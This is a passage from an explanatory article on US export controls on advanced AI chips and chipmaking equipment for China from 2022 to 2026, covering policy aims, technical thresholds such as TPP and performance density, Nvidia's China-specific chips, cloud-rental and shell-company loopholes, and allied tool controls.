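# US semiconductor export controls on China and the AI race, 2022 to 2024

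## Why the United States stopped selling its best AI chips to China

US semiconductor export controls on China are federal rules that restrict Chinese purchases of advanced computer chips and the machines, parts and software needed to make them. The Biden administration introduced the rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. They are best known for ending legal sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

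An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does many calculations at once. Training an AI model requires this ability because billions of internal numbers must be adjusted repeatedly as the model processes an enormous body of text or images. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, takes far too much calculation for a single chip, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips linked in data centres. Twelve thousand chips can do in about a month what would take one chip a thousand years, if they can exchange results without long delays. The speed of the links therefore matters as well as the speed of the chips.

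Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, led the design of AI chips in 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 report by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cited an estimate that Nvidia accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia kept customers partly through CUDA, its software for programming the chips, which they would have to replace if they switched to a rival. Neither company runs its own factories, so both send their designs to manufacturers abroad, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, whose production lines depend on American machines.

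The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Sellers must obtain an export licence from BIS before shipping a controlled item. Where BIS applies a "presumption of denial", it refuses most applications, so the licence requirement is nearly a ban. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations to which exports need a special licence. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so BIS can forbid a Taiwanese factory to make an AI chip for a Chinese customer.

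### From a comfortable lead to the largest possible one

Before 2022, the United States sought only a limited lead over its rivals in chips. Allen's CSIS report put the traditional lead at two process nodes, or generations of chip manufacturing. Officials called the policy a "sliding scale". As American industry advanced, the export limit rose, and companies could sell goods that had once been cutting-edge.

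Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the policy of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" at a summit on emerging technologies on 16 September 2022. According to the White House's text of his speech, he said that the times no longer allowed that approach. The United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as memory chips and advanced logic chips, which do the calculating.

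Sullivan's reasoning drew partly on the war in Ukraine. The United States and its allies had imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia earlier that year, and he said these had driven Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that, besides preventing transfers of technology, export controls could harm an adversary and over time weaken its forces in the field.

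A sliding limit rises as the best chips improve. Allen expected the administration to keep its new limit fixed, so that the gap between the chips China could buy and those everyone else could buy would grow every year.

William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the same think tank, saw a sharp break with the past. Within days of the speech, he complained in a CSIS column, *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, that Sullivan had abandoned a long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items". He also wrote that Sullivan had left out the cost to American technology companies, which depend partly on export revenue and which the country relies on for its next innovations.

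The slogan that later stuck to the policy, "small yard, high fence", does not appear in the published text of the September speech. Sullivan used it on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued the first rule, when he presented the National Security Strategy at Georgetown University. He said that think tanks, universities and conferences had cited the idea for years, and added: "We are now implementing it" (White House, 2022). He said that chokepoints for foundational technologies belonged inside the yard and that the fence around them had to be high. The idea was older than the administration, since Reinsch had treated a near-identical formula as established policy three weeks before and had accused Sullivan of dropping it.

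By 27 April 2023, "a small yard and a high fence" had become the standard defence of the chip rules. Sullivan used the phrase that day at an event recorded in *The Biden Administration's International Economic Agenda* (2023), from the think tank Brookings, and described the rules as tailored measures on "a narrow slice of technology".

The two goals are compatible because "small yard" refers to how many technologies the government restricts, and "as large of a lead as possible" refers to how far ahead it wants to be in each of them. A government could pursue an unlimited lead in a short list of technologies, but keeping it short is difficult.

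### What the government said it wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its official reasons in the preamble to the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said supercomputers helped design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. BIS also wrote that the Chinese state was using AI tools to track its citizens without regard for their basic rights.

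BIS's explanation refers to AI throughout and mentions China's declared plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it treats AI as one of several uses for a powerful computer. BIS said it meant to limit China's AI and supercomputing "for uses that are contrary to" American security and foreign policy. On paper, that wording allows for other kinds of Chinese AI.

A year later, the emphasis had moved to the AI models that the chips could train. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that advanced models trained on these chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted such models to surpass the military power of the United States and its allies. According to *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), an advisory from the law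 firm Arnold & Porter, BIS redrew its technical limits to catch chips useful for training advanced AI with potential military applications. Another firm, Baker McKenzie (2023), noted that BIS was asking for public comments on access to cloud computing for building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. This request suggests that BIS was concerned with more than missiles. A third firm, Akin, concluded in *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* that the 2023 rules aimed in large part to inhibit "frontier" models in China.

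Allen had reached a stronger conclusion in October 2022 by looking at how the parts of the policy fitted together. He began with a criticism that was common in September, when the public knew only that the government had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best chips to China. Critics said Chinese chip designers had failed because they could not win customers from Nvidia, and without customers they could not pay for better designs. They argued that a ban on Nvidia's sales would give these designers customers, which would hurt Chinese data centres for a few years but permanently strengthen the Chinese chip industry.

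Allen accepted the reasoning but denied that it fitted the full policy. In the CSIS report, he described what he called four interlocking chokeholds in the October rule. China could not buy the best AI chips. If its companies tried to design their own, they would face restrictions on American design software and find foreign factories closed to them. If they tried to manufacture chips at home, they would lack American chipmaking tools, and if they tried to build the tools, they would lack American components. Allen thought this went beyond guarding a lead and amounted to "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. He also inferred that the administration must have accepted that AI would transform economic and military power, or it would not have used so much leverage on it.

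This is an outsider's interpretation of the government's motives, and it rests mostly on how the rule was designed. The 2022 limit covered only chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips, so China could still buy the processors used in video game consoles. Allen took this as a sign that the target was the data centres that train and run large AI models. But the same combination is also characteristic of chips for supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions, which BIS said was its concern. Because the limit fits both explanations, choosing between them depends on what officials said, starting with why they thought banning sales to the military alone would fail.

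### Why the ban covered the whole country

Governments had usually aimed export controls at particular buyers, such as a weapons programme or a military laboratory. Companies had to refuse to deal with the buyers a government named, while commercial trade continued as before.

That approach works only if the seller can tell who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the goods. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian companies and its armed forces, makes both harder to tell. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that existing controls on Americans who assist foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if those people knew what they were contributing to, and that fusion made this harder to know. BIS therefore required a licence for help to Chinese chip factories even where nobody could determine the precise end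 use. The same argument applies to chip sales.

Earlier controls on named organisations had also failed. In February 2015 BIS placed four Chinese organisations on the Entity List over supercomputers that it believed were contributing to nuclear explosive activities. According to Allen's CSIS report, the Obama administration had blocked Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputing centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales stopped, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university used them to build new world-leading supercomputers. BIS kept adding organisations to the list, including five in 2019 and seven in 2021, and by October 2022 the list contained 28 that it considered relevant. Allen observed that a Chinese organisation can change its shell company in days or weeks, far faster than the Commerce Department had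 been able to list one.

If the Chinese military can use any Chinese company's computers, and false buyers can get around any list of banned customers, then only a national ban is certain to keep chips from the military. Allen thought the administration had given up trying to separate military from commercial customers for the most advanced chips. Under the new policy, even an American company could not bring these chips to its own data centre in China.

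The argument is serious but has two weaknesses. First, the Xeon case shows that buyers can hide behind shell companies, which can just as well be outside China. Allen himself warned that Chinese cloud firms might buy more chips than they needed for their foreign data centres and smuggle the surplus home. A national ban therefore makes diversion harder without ending it. Second, if fusion prevents chip exporters from telling a civilian buyer from a military one, the same is true for exporters of sensors, engines or software. Fusion therefore explains why any control the government adopts must cover the whole country, but it doesn't help anyone decide which goods to control.

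### Was the aim to slow Chinese AI?

Officials denied wanting to hold China back. At Brookings in April 2023, Sullivan rejected Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade" and said the United States was not cutting off trade. According to the Brookings transcript, moderator David Wessel asked him whether a prosperous and growing China was in the American interest, and Sullivan replied by citing Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who had said the government was not trying to constrain China's economic growth.

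These denials concern the Chinese economy as a whole and leave open whether the government wanted to hold back China's most capable AI models. Sullivan later largely conceded that it did. Presenting a national security memorandum on AI at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024, while still national security adviser, he said that the administration had acted to limit competitors' access to the chips "necessary to train and use frontier AI systems with national security implications". It remains unclear when the administration adopted this aim and how much it mattered compared with the older military concerns.

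In mid-2025, after leaving government, Sullivan told Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that in office he had taken very seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years. He said he had met the leaders of all the frontier laboratories and thought policy had to treat very powerful AI as a distinct possibility, but not a certainty. Former officials have reasons to present themselves as far-sighted, but this account is consistent with his 2024 speech. In that speech, he described experts as divided between those who expected explosive progress within the decade and those who expected a plateau, and said the government must prepare for the entire range.

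Sullivan made a more modest claim about the origin of the controls than Allen's reading would suggest. He told Labenz that the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input that it could turn into a military or intelligence advantage. Generative AI and large language models, he said, later "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". The timing supports his account, since BIS published its first rule almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan had listed AI as one computing technology alongside microelectronics and quantum systems, and had put biotechnology and clean energy on the same level as computing.

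The evidence suggests that the purpose of the controls changed. In 2022 the government saw advanced chips as a general military input, with AI prominent among their uses. By late 2023 it wanted to keep frontier models themselves from China, at least for military applications. Allen was probably too early in attributing the controls entirely to the AI race, but he described well where the policy was going.

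Labenz said that defenders of the controls had first spoken of denying China certain military applications, then of denying it frontier models, and lately of making sure that America could run ten times as many AI workers. At some point, he argued, this becomes a general denial of the benefits of AI, and a Chinese citizen might fairly ask whether Washington wants to take away an AI doctor. Sullivan said that it did not, and that he did not expect the controls to have that result. He granted that the same chips serve both medicine and weapons, but given the ties between Chinese technology companies and the armed forces, he saw no enforceable way to allow one use and prevent the other. He also said that he wanted the United States to reach the most powerful AI first, and that keeping high-end chips from China helped.

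One can accept his account of the motive and still think Labenz had a point. Even if the controls are aimed at weapons, they apply to every buyer in China, and most of those buyers will feel targeted.

### A yard without an obvious edge

If the goal is a lead of two generations, further restrictions do nothing for it once the United States has that lead. They would always serve the goal of a lead "as large as possible", because almost any sale that helps a rival leaves the lead smaller than it could have been. Wessel raised a similar point at Brookings. He told Sullivan that maximum lead "didn't sound like a national security argument" and asked whether the United States was simply determined to stop China from competing in advanced technologies.

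In the Brookings transcript, Sullivan answered by distinguishing the pursuit of American leadership from restrictions on technology. The September speech had argued unapologetically for American leadership over all other countries, but mostly through investment, talent and alliances, with only a short passage on export controls. Restrictions followed a separate rule, "small yard, high fence", which meant strict controls on a narrow set of technologies.

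That is a fair description of the speech, but there is still pressure to widen the yard, and some of it comes from the technology itself. If BIS keeps its limit fixed while chips improve, more and more ordinary products will exceed it. Allen noted in 2022 that the limit affected a fairly small part of market demand. Left unchanged, it would affect a much larger part ten years later. Evasion adds to the pressure, since each gap that buyers find is a reason to restrict something more.

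In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule to cover more kinds of chips and extended the licence requirement from China to many other countries. A member of Congress had passed on a complaint that the first rule was too broad, and the Bureau replied in the same document that it intended the controls to be "as focused as possible". Lawyers at Arnold & Porter commented on the scope of the controls in the title of their advisory.

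Sullivan offered something closer to a test on 23 October 2024, in a second Brookings appearance, published as Brookings' *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024). Before restricting a technology, he said, the administration asked at least four questions:

- Is the technology foundational to national security, or likely to become so?
- Does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors are working hard to erase, or is it behind and open to coercion?
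- Can competitors quickly find a substitute, at home or in a third country?
- How broad a coalition of allies would support the control, and for how long?

He added that the yard was small and that the government was "not looking to expand it needlessly", which implies that it might expand the yard if it saw a need. The questions about substitutes and allies limit the controls to ones that would work. Only the question about national security concerns what the government ought to want, and it can be interpreted broadly because it includes the phrase "likely to become".

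Sullivan was franker after he left office about what had limited the controls. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the ChinaTalk podcast, Jordan Schneider asked him what had held the doctrine back from its maximal form, in which everything gets cut off. Sullivan cited the risk of retaliation, such as a Chinese embargo on the rare earth metals that many advanced products require. He also cited the wish to keep a threshold between security concerns and ordinary commerce, and the political need to win support from allies, American companies and a divided government. He admitted that working with allies instead of coercing them had let China obtain more chipmaking equipment than it otherwise would have.

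Sullivan also recalled a breakfast with a technology expert whose only objection to the slogan was that the yard should be big and include even older types of chip. Sullivan answered this objection by pointing to 2025, when President Donald Trump put tariffs of 145 percent on Chinese goods and China retaliated forcefully. He thought the contrast with the previous three years favoured an aggressive policy applied with care, because the United States could sustain it for longer. This argument for prudence would be much weaker if China became less able to retaliate. Sullivan told Schneider that there was "no algorithm" for such judgments and that the administration had got some of the levels wrong, including the 2022 limit on the speed of links between chips.

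## Which AI chips China could buy, and how the limit moved

The limit on link speed that Sullivan came to regret was half of a two-part test. BIS put the test in category 3A090, a new entry in its list of goods that need an export licence. A chip belonged in the category only if it could both calculate fast enough and exchange data with other chips fast enough. Nvidia could therefore sell a powerful chip to China without a licence by slowing only its links, and it soon did.

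### The two-part test of October 2022

AI chips work on numbers of different lengths, measured in bits. Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers, while a finished model can often run on 8-bit ones. A chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a simple count of operations would depend on which length the seller chose to advertise. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. BIS gave the example that 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reach the limit, and so do 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

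Sellers had to use the chip's theoretical peak speed, with every part working at once, and take the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. They could leave out gains from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and often doubles the advertised speed.

The limit on links, or interconnect bandwidth, was 600 gigabytes per second, totaled across all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions. BIS did not count traffic between the chip and its working memory. The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600, so a software lock that the buyer could undo would not have exempted a chip. A seller could not avoid the rule by putting the chip inside a server, because a companion category, 4A090, covered computers containing such chips.

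Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for example, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly over the limit. NVLink, which connects Nvidia chips to each other, ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second on the A100. Both figures met the test, so the A100 needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

The A800 was an A100 with NVLink reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. Its ordinary connection to the host computer added 64, for a total of 464. The A800's calculation score of 4,992 was still over the limit, but its link speed was now under the separate limit for links, so Chinese companies could buy as many as they liked. Nvidia did the same with its next generation. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit. Its NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second. The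 H800, made for China, kept the H100's speed on AI calculations but had its NVLink cut to 400.

According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), the A800 was a top seller in China until the US government changed the rules. BIS concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, as quoted by CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University. Slow links between chips delay training only when the chips have to wait for one another. Engineers can shorten the wait by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, or by sending one batch of results while the chips calculate the next, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained a model on H800s.

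But the link limit had kept gaming chips outside the 2022 rule, so if BIS dropped it, BIS would need another way to distinguish gaming chips from data-centre chips.

### The repair of October 2023

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was removing interconnect bandwidth from the test. In the rule itself, BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the measure, but the new limits contain no bandwidth figure.

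BIS kept the limit on calculation at 4,800 and renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP). Exporters had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", and BIS supplied a more exact one. CSET found the new measure extremely similar to the old one, and the A100 still scores 4,992, which is above the limit.

Those changes were enough to stop sales of the A800 and H800. On their own, though, they would have let a Chinese company buy weaker chips in larger numbers, since two chips that each score 2,500 can do as much arithmetic as one A100. CSET thought this was probably why officials wanted a lower threshold of 1,600. Applied to every chip, however, that threshold would also have covered discontinued data centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to restrict.

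BIS's solution was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Its area includes the small memories built into it but not the separate memory stacks beside it. Newer manufacturing methods fit more calculation into each square millimetre, so density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is.

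Nvidia's V100 data centre chip, from 2017, and its L4, from 2023, have similar TPPs of 2,000 and about 1,940. The V100 uses 815 square millimetres of silicon and the L4 only about 294, so their performance densities are roughly 2.5 and 6.6. The L4 also uses about a quarter of the electricity, which matters a great deal when running thousands of chips. Under the new thresholds, China could buy the V100 freely, but the L4 needed a licence because of its higher density.

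For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule set these levels:

- **Full licence:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Notification:** a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.
- **Neither:** any data centre chip below these levels, unless another export rule applies to it.

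Notification was a lighter procedure for chips just under the main limit. The seller had to notify BIS before the first shipment to China under a purchase order. BIS then had 25 days to decide with other agencies whether the sale could go ahead or needed an ordinary licence. Sales to military users did not qualify. CSET described the procedure as an expedited licence and noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would apply.

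Chips for other uses, such as gaming, never needed a full licence under this category, but sellers had to notify BIS if a chip's TPP reached 4,800, as it did for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. According to CSET, BIS would decide whether a chip counted as a data centre chip by looking at its features and how the company advertised it. Sellers also had to calculate TPP and density for a whole circuit board, so they could not avoid the limits by mounting several weak chips together.

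The table applies both rules to Nvidia's specifications. Link speeds are for NVLink alone.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Licence |
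| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Below the limit | Free to sell |

The A800 now exceeded both limits, with a TPP above 4,800 and a density above 5.92. If Nvidia had disabled enough of the chip to bring its TPP just under 4,800, its density would have fallen to about 5.8, which was still in the notification range. A chip that size needed a TPP below 2,400 to avoid notification as well.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came in just below that figure. It is a heavily reduced version of the H100 that performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by the H100's 814 square millimetres of silicon gives a density of 2.9. The H20's TPP is 32 points, a little over one percent, below the first notification range, and its density is below the 3.2 minimum for the second. The large die helped, because unused silicon still counts as area and lowers the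 density.

The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed, which severely limits its use for training. But it has the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, which BIS no longer measured, and it reads its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the standard H100. Neither TPP nor density includes memory speed. Yet memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished language model, because the chip repeatedly reads the model's stored numbers as it produces text. The 2023 limit was therefore much stricter about chips for training models than about chips for running them. That fit BIS's stated concern with training, but it became a weakness as companies began to use more of their computing power to run models.

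### Which countries, and whose companies

A limit on sales to China does little if Chinese companies can take delivery in another country. The 2022 chip rule applied to China and Macau. The 2023 rule added 43 countries by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. It expected to approve most applications for the rest of these countries, but the government would still learn from the applications who was buying the chips. BIS said it was responding to reports that buyers were diverting restricted goods through third countries.

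Sellers also now needed a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. CSET reported that BIS had never before used the location of a company's headquarters in this way. The bureau wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad and continuing to train their models there.

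CSET's examples show how the two changes worked together. BIS would probably approve H100s for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, and refuse them to a Saudi subsidiary of China's Alibaba. If the Chinese company Tencent wanted H100s for a subsidiary in Germany, BIS would probably judge the application on its merits. Chips in the notification tier faced far looser controls. A Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam could buy the RTX 4090 without a licence or a notification, although shipping the same card to China required a notification.

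Under the headquarters rule, a seller needed a licence only if it knew that such a company was a party to the sale. So the rule was effective against Alibaba or Tencent buying under their own names, but less so against shell companies.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could use chips without buying them by renting time on them from a cloud provider over the internet. The provider owns the chips and keeps them in its data centre, while the customer sends in data and a program and receives the results. Export controls generally apply when goods change hands or cross a border, and renting time on a chip involves neither.

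BIS knew about the problem of cloud access in 2023. CSIS had already found that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, was renting access to A100s through third parties. BIS asked for comments on cloud access that year but did not restrict it. Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries could still rent advanced chips from any cloud provider headquartered outside the embargoed countries. CSET pointed out that these providers included American ones.

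This undid much of what the headquarters rule had achieved. Tencent might need a licence to own H100s in Germany, but it could rent the same chips from a German company without one. The provider can cut off the service, and US officials can ask it who its customers are, but a rented chip trains a model as fast as one the developer owns.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not among the countries that BIS added in 2023, so a local buyer without a Chinese parent needed no licence. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International and similar firms used this gap to build data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sell the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

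### What became of the limit

China could buy the H20 freely until April 2025, when Nvidia told investors that the US government had begun to require a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. BIS was again using bandwidth as a test, this time through a notice to the company rather than a published threshold. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August, President Trump confirmed a deal giving the government 15 percent of the revenue from the sales.

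A larger change followed within months. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Among other conditions, the chip must already be on sale in the United States. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has larger, faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit and almost seven times that of the H20.

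The threshold did not change, and sellers still needed a licence. BIS changed how it would handle licence applications, which matters more to a buyer than the threshold does. A policy of considering such sales is hard to reconcile with the earlier aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, because this headquarters rule was older than the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements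 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), traced the requirement to 17 November 2023, when the second chip rule took effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted against overseas rental of computing power three years after asking for comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

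According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's advisory *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a significant volume means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, at one data centre or at several that operate as a unit. This threshold is low compared with the many thousands of chips that developers use to train a frontier model. A Chinese company could still rent smaller blocks of chips in unconnected data centres, but these would be more useful for running models than for training a large one.

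The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, although BIS normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end.

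The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November 2026, but it gives data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. If they continue without one after mid-February 2027, they face restrictions on future chip purchases. BIS will decide these applications case by case, as it does for H200s shipped to China. For chips more powerful than the H200, that is more lenient than the presumption of denial that the January policy kept for direct sales. On paper, a Chinese company therefore still has a better chance of renting the most advanced chips abroad than of buying them.

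## Blocking China from making its own AI chips

Chinese data centres still had money to spend after the ban on sales, but they could no longer buy the top American chips. Allen acknowledged in his 2022 report for CSIS that the ban alone would have sent these customers to Chinese chip designers. The likely beneficiaries included Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips, and Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. BIS therefore added controls on other stages of chipmaking, from the design software to the parts inside the factory machines.

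### Foreign factories and design software

Designers use electronic design automation software to draw up a chip's blueprint before a contract manufacturer such as TSMC makes the chip. The three leading suppliers of this software are Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor, a subsidiary of Germany's Siemens. According to CSIS, all three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States. BIS already refused to let them sell to the 28 or so Chinese chip design and supercomputing organisations on its lists.

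A software ban is weak on its own, because a designer can go on using a pirated copy or one it bought earlier. BIS dealt with this by applying the foreign direct product rule to chip manufacturing. Foreign manufacturers that relied on American machines could not make chips above the AI limits for any Chinese company, wherever it got its software. Allen reads the rule as barring them from making any chips at all for the listed organisations.

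In 2020 the first Trump administration had already stopped TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, and Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, dropped out of the market for several years. But Huawei was planning to get around the restriction by designing its chips in China and having a Chinese factory make them with older technology. BIS had to target the factories to prevent this.

### Tools, parts and people

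A factory builds a chip in layers. Some machines deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, lithography machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, and etching machines cut the pattern into the film. Other machines measure the result and look for defects. American companies lead in several of these categories, and CSIS found no advanced chip factory that could operate without their equipment.

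BIS defined an advanced factory by what it makes:

- **Logic chips** at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, which in practice means chips with the fin-shaped transistors that the industry adopted at that stage, or their successors.
- **DRAM**, the short-term memory in computers and phones, at 18 nanometres and below.
- **NAND**, the flash memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more.

Exporters needed a licence to sell machines useful only for advanced chips to any buyer in China. Many other machines, including most inspection and measuring tools, work equally well for old and new chips, and BIS barred these only from factories above the thresholds. SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, could buy an American measuring tool for its 28-nanometre line but not for its 14-nanometre line. Since SMIC was already producing at 14 nanometres, Allen concluded that the government wanted to close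 existing production lines as well as prevent better ones.

BIS also required licences for parts that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking tools. It barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even when no American goods were involved. This mattered because toolmakers station engineers at their customers' factories to adjust and repair the machines. Allen expected factories without this help, or without spare parts, to slow down or stop.

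### The agreement with Japan and the Netherlands

American rules alone could not stop China from making its own AI chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies also make chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and it dominates the market for the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American companies in deposition and etching equipment. If a Chinese factory could replace an American machine with a Japanese one, American companies would lose sales without any reduction in China's chip production.

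Officials from the three countries reached an agreement in Washington in late January 2023. They never published it, so outsiders know its terms only from the national rules that followed. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tool on 23 July 2023. The Dutch government, which had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, extended its controls to ASML's more capable DUV machines on 1 September, but let ASML deliver some of them until the end of the year. Neither country adopted an equivalent of the American rule on persons. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, another report by Allen, the allies still had no comparable controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers in December 2024.

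Chinese factories used the more than nine months between the American rule and the first allied one to stock up on chipmaking tools. According to Asia Business Daily's *Due to US export restrictions, China stockpiles semiconductor equipment*, a November 2023 report to the US Congress found that China's imports of these tools from the Netherlands had risen 96 percent that year. Japan's tool exports to China also rose after Japan's controls took effect.

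Using trade records, Kim, Oh and Kwon (2024) found in *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* that China's imports of chipmaking tools fell 32.5 percent after the October 2022 rule. The three economists work at the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a government research institute. They compared Chinese regions and supplier countries, and found that the decline was concentrated in regions with advanced factories and foreign-owned plants, such as those of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix. Korean toolmakers' sales to China fell substantially, while Dutch sales rose.

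An earlier brief from KIEP, *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea* (2023), offers a reason for the Korean losses. Korean tools complement American ones, so a factory that cannot get American machines for a new line has little use for Korean ones. The brief found that Korean tool exports to every Chinese region fell, and that total imports dropped sharply in Beijing, Shanghai, Anhui and Hubei, where Chinese companies dominate.

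The regional pattern is good evidence that the controls had an effect, because advanced factories should have suffered most, but the 32.5 percent figure is a less reliable measure of the effect's size. Memory makers worldwide cut investment in 2023 because prices had collapsed, and the United States had allowed Samsung and SK hynix to keep supplying their Chinese plants, so some of the decline in those plants' regions probably came from the slump. Chinese buying also recovered strongly later in 2023, and the Dutch share of China's tool imports more than doubled after that year, according to the data company CEIC. The controls delayed purchases and changed which suppliers made the sales, but they did not keep China in a general shortage of tools.

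### Shell companies and a 7-nanometre phone

The ban on supplying advanced factories was the strictest part of the 2022 package, but a seller broke it only if it knew it was supplying one. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had set up networks of shell companies and partner firms to buy American equipment under false pretences. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Allen, accused SMIC of ordering tools for "28nm" production and using them to make 7-nanometre chips. They thought some people at the toolmakers might know this and be "turning a blind eye". A seller can't easily disprove a buyer's claim that tools are for 28nm production, since most of the machines can be used for both.

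In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made its main processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7-nanometre process. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used DUV light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines closer together than about 80 nanometres, roughly twice the spacing that a 7-nanometre chip needs.

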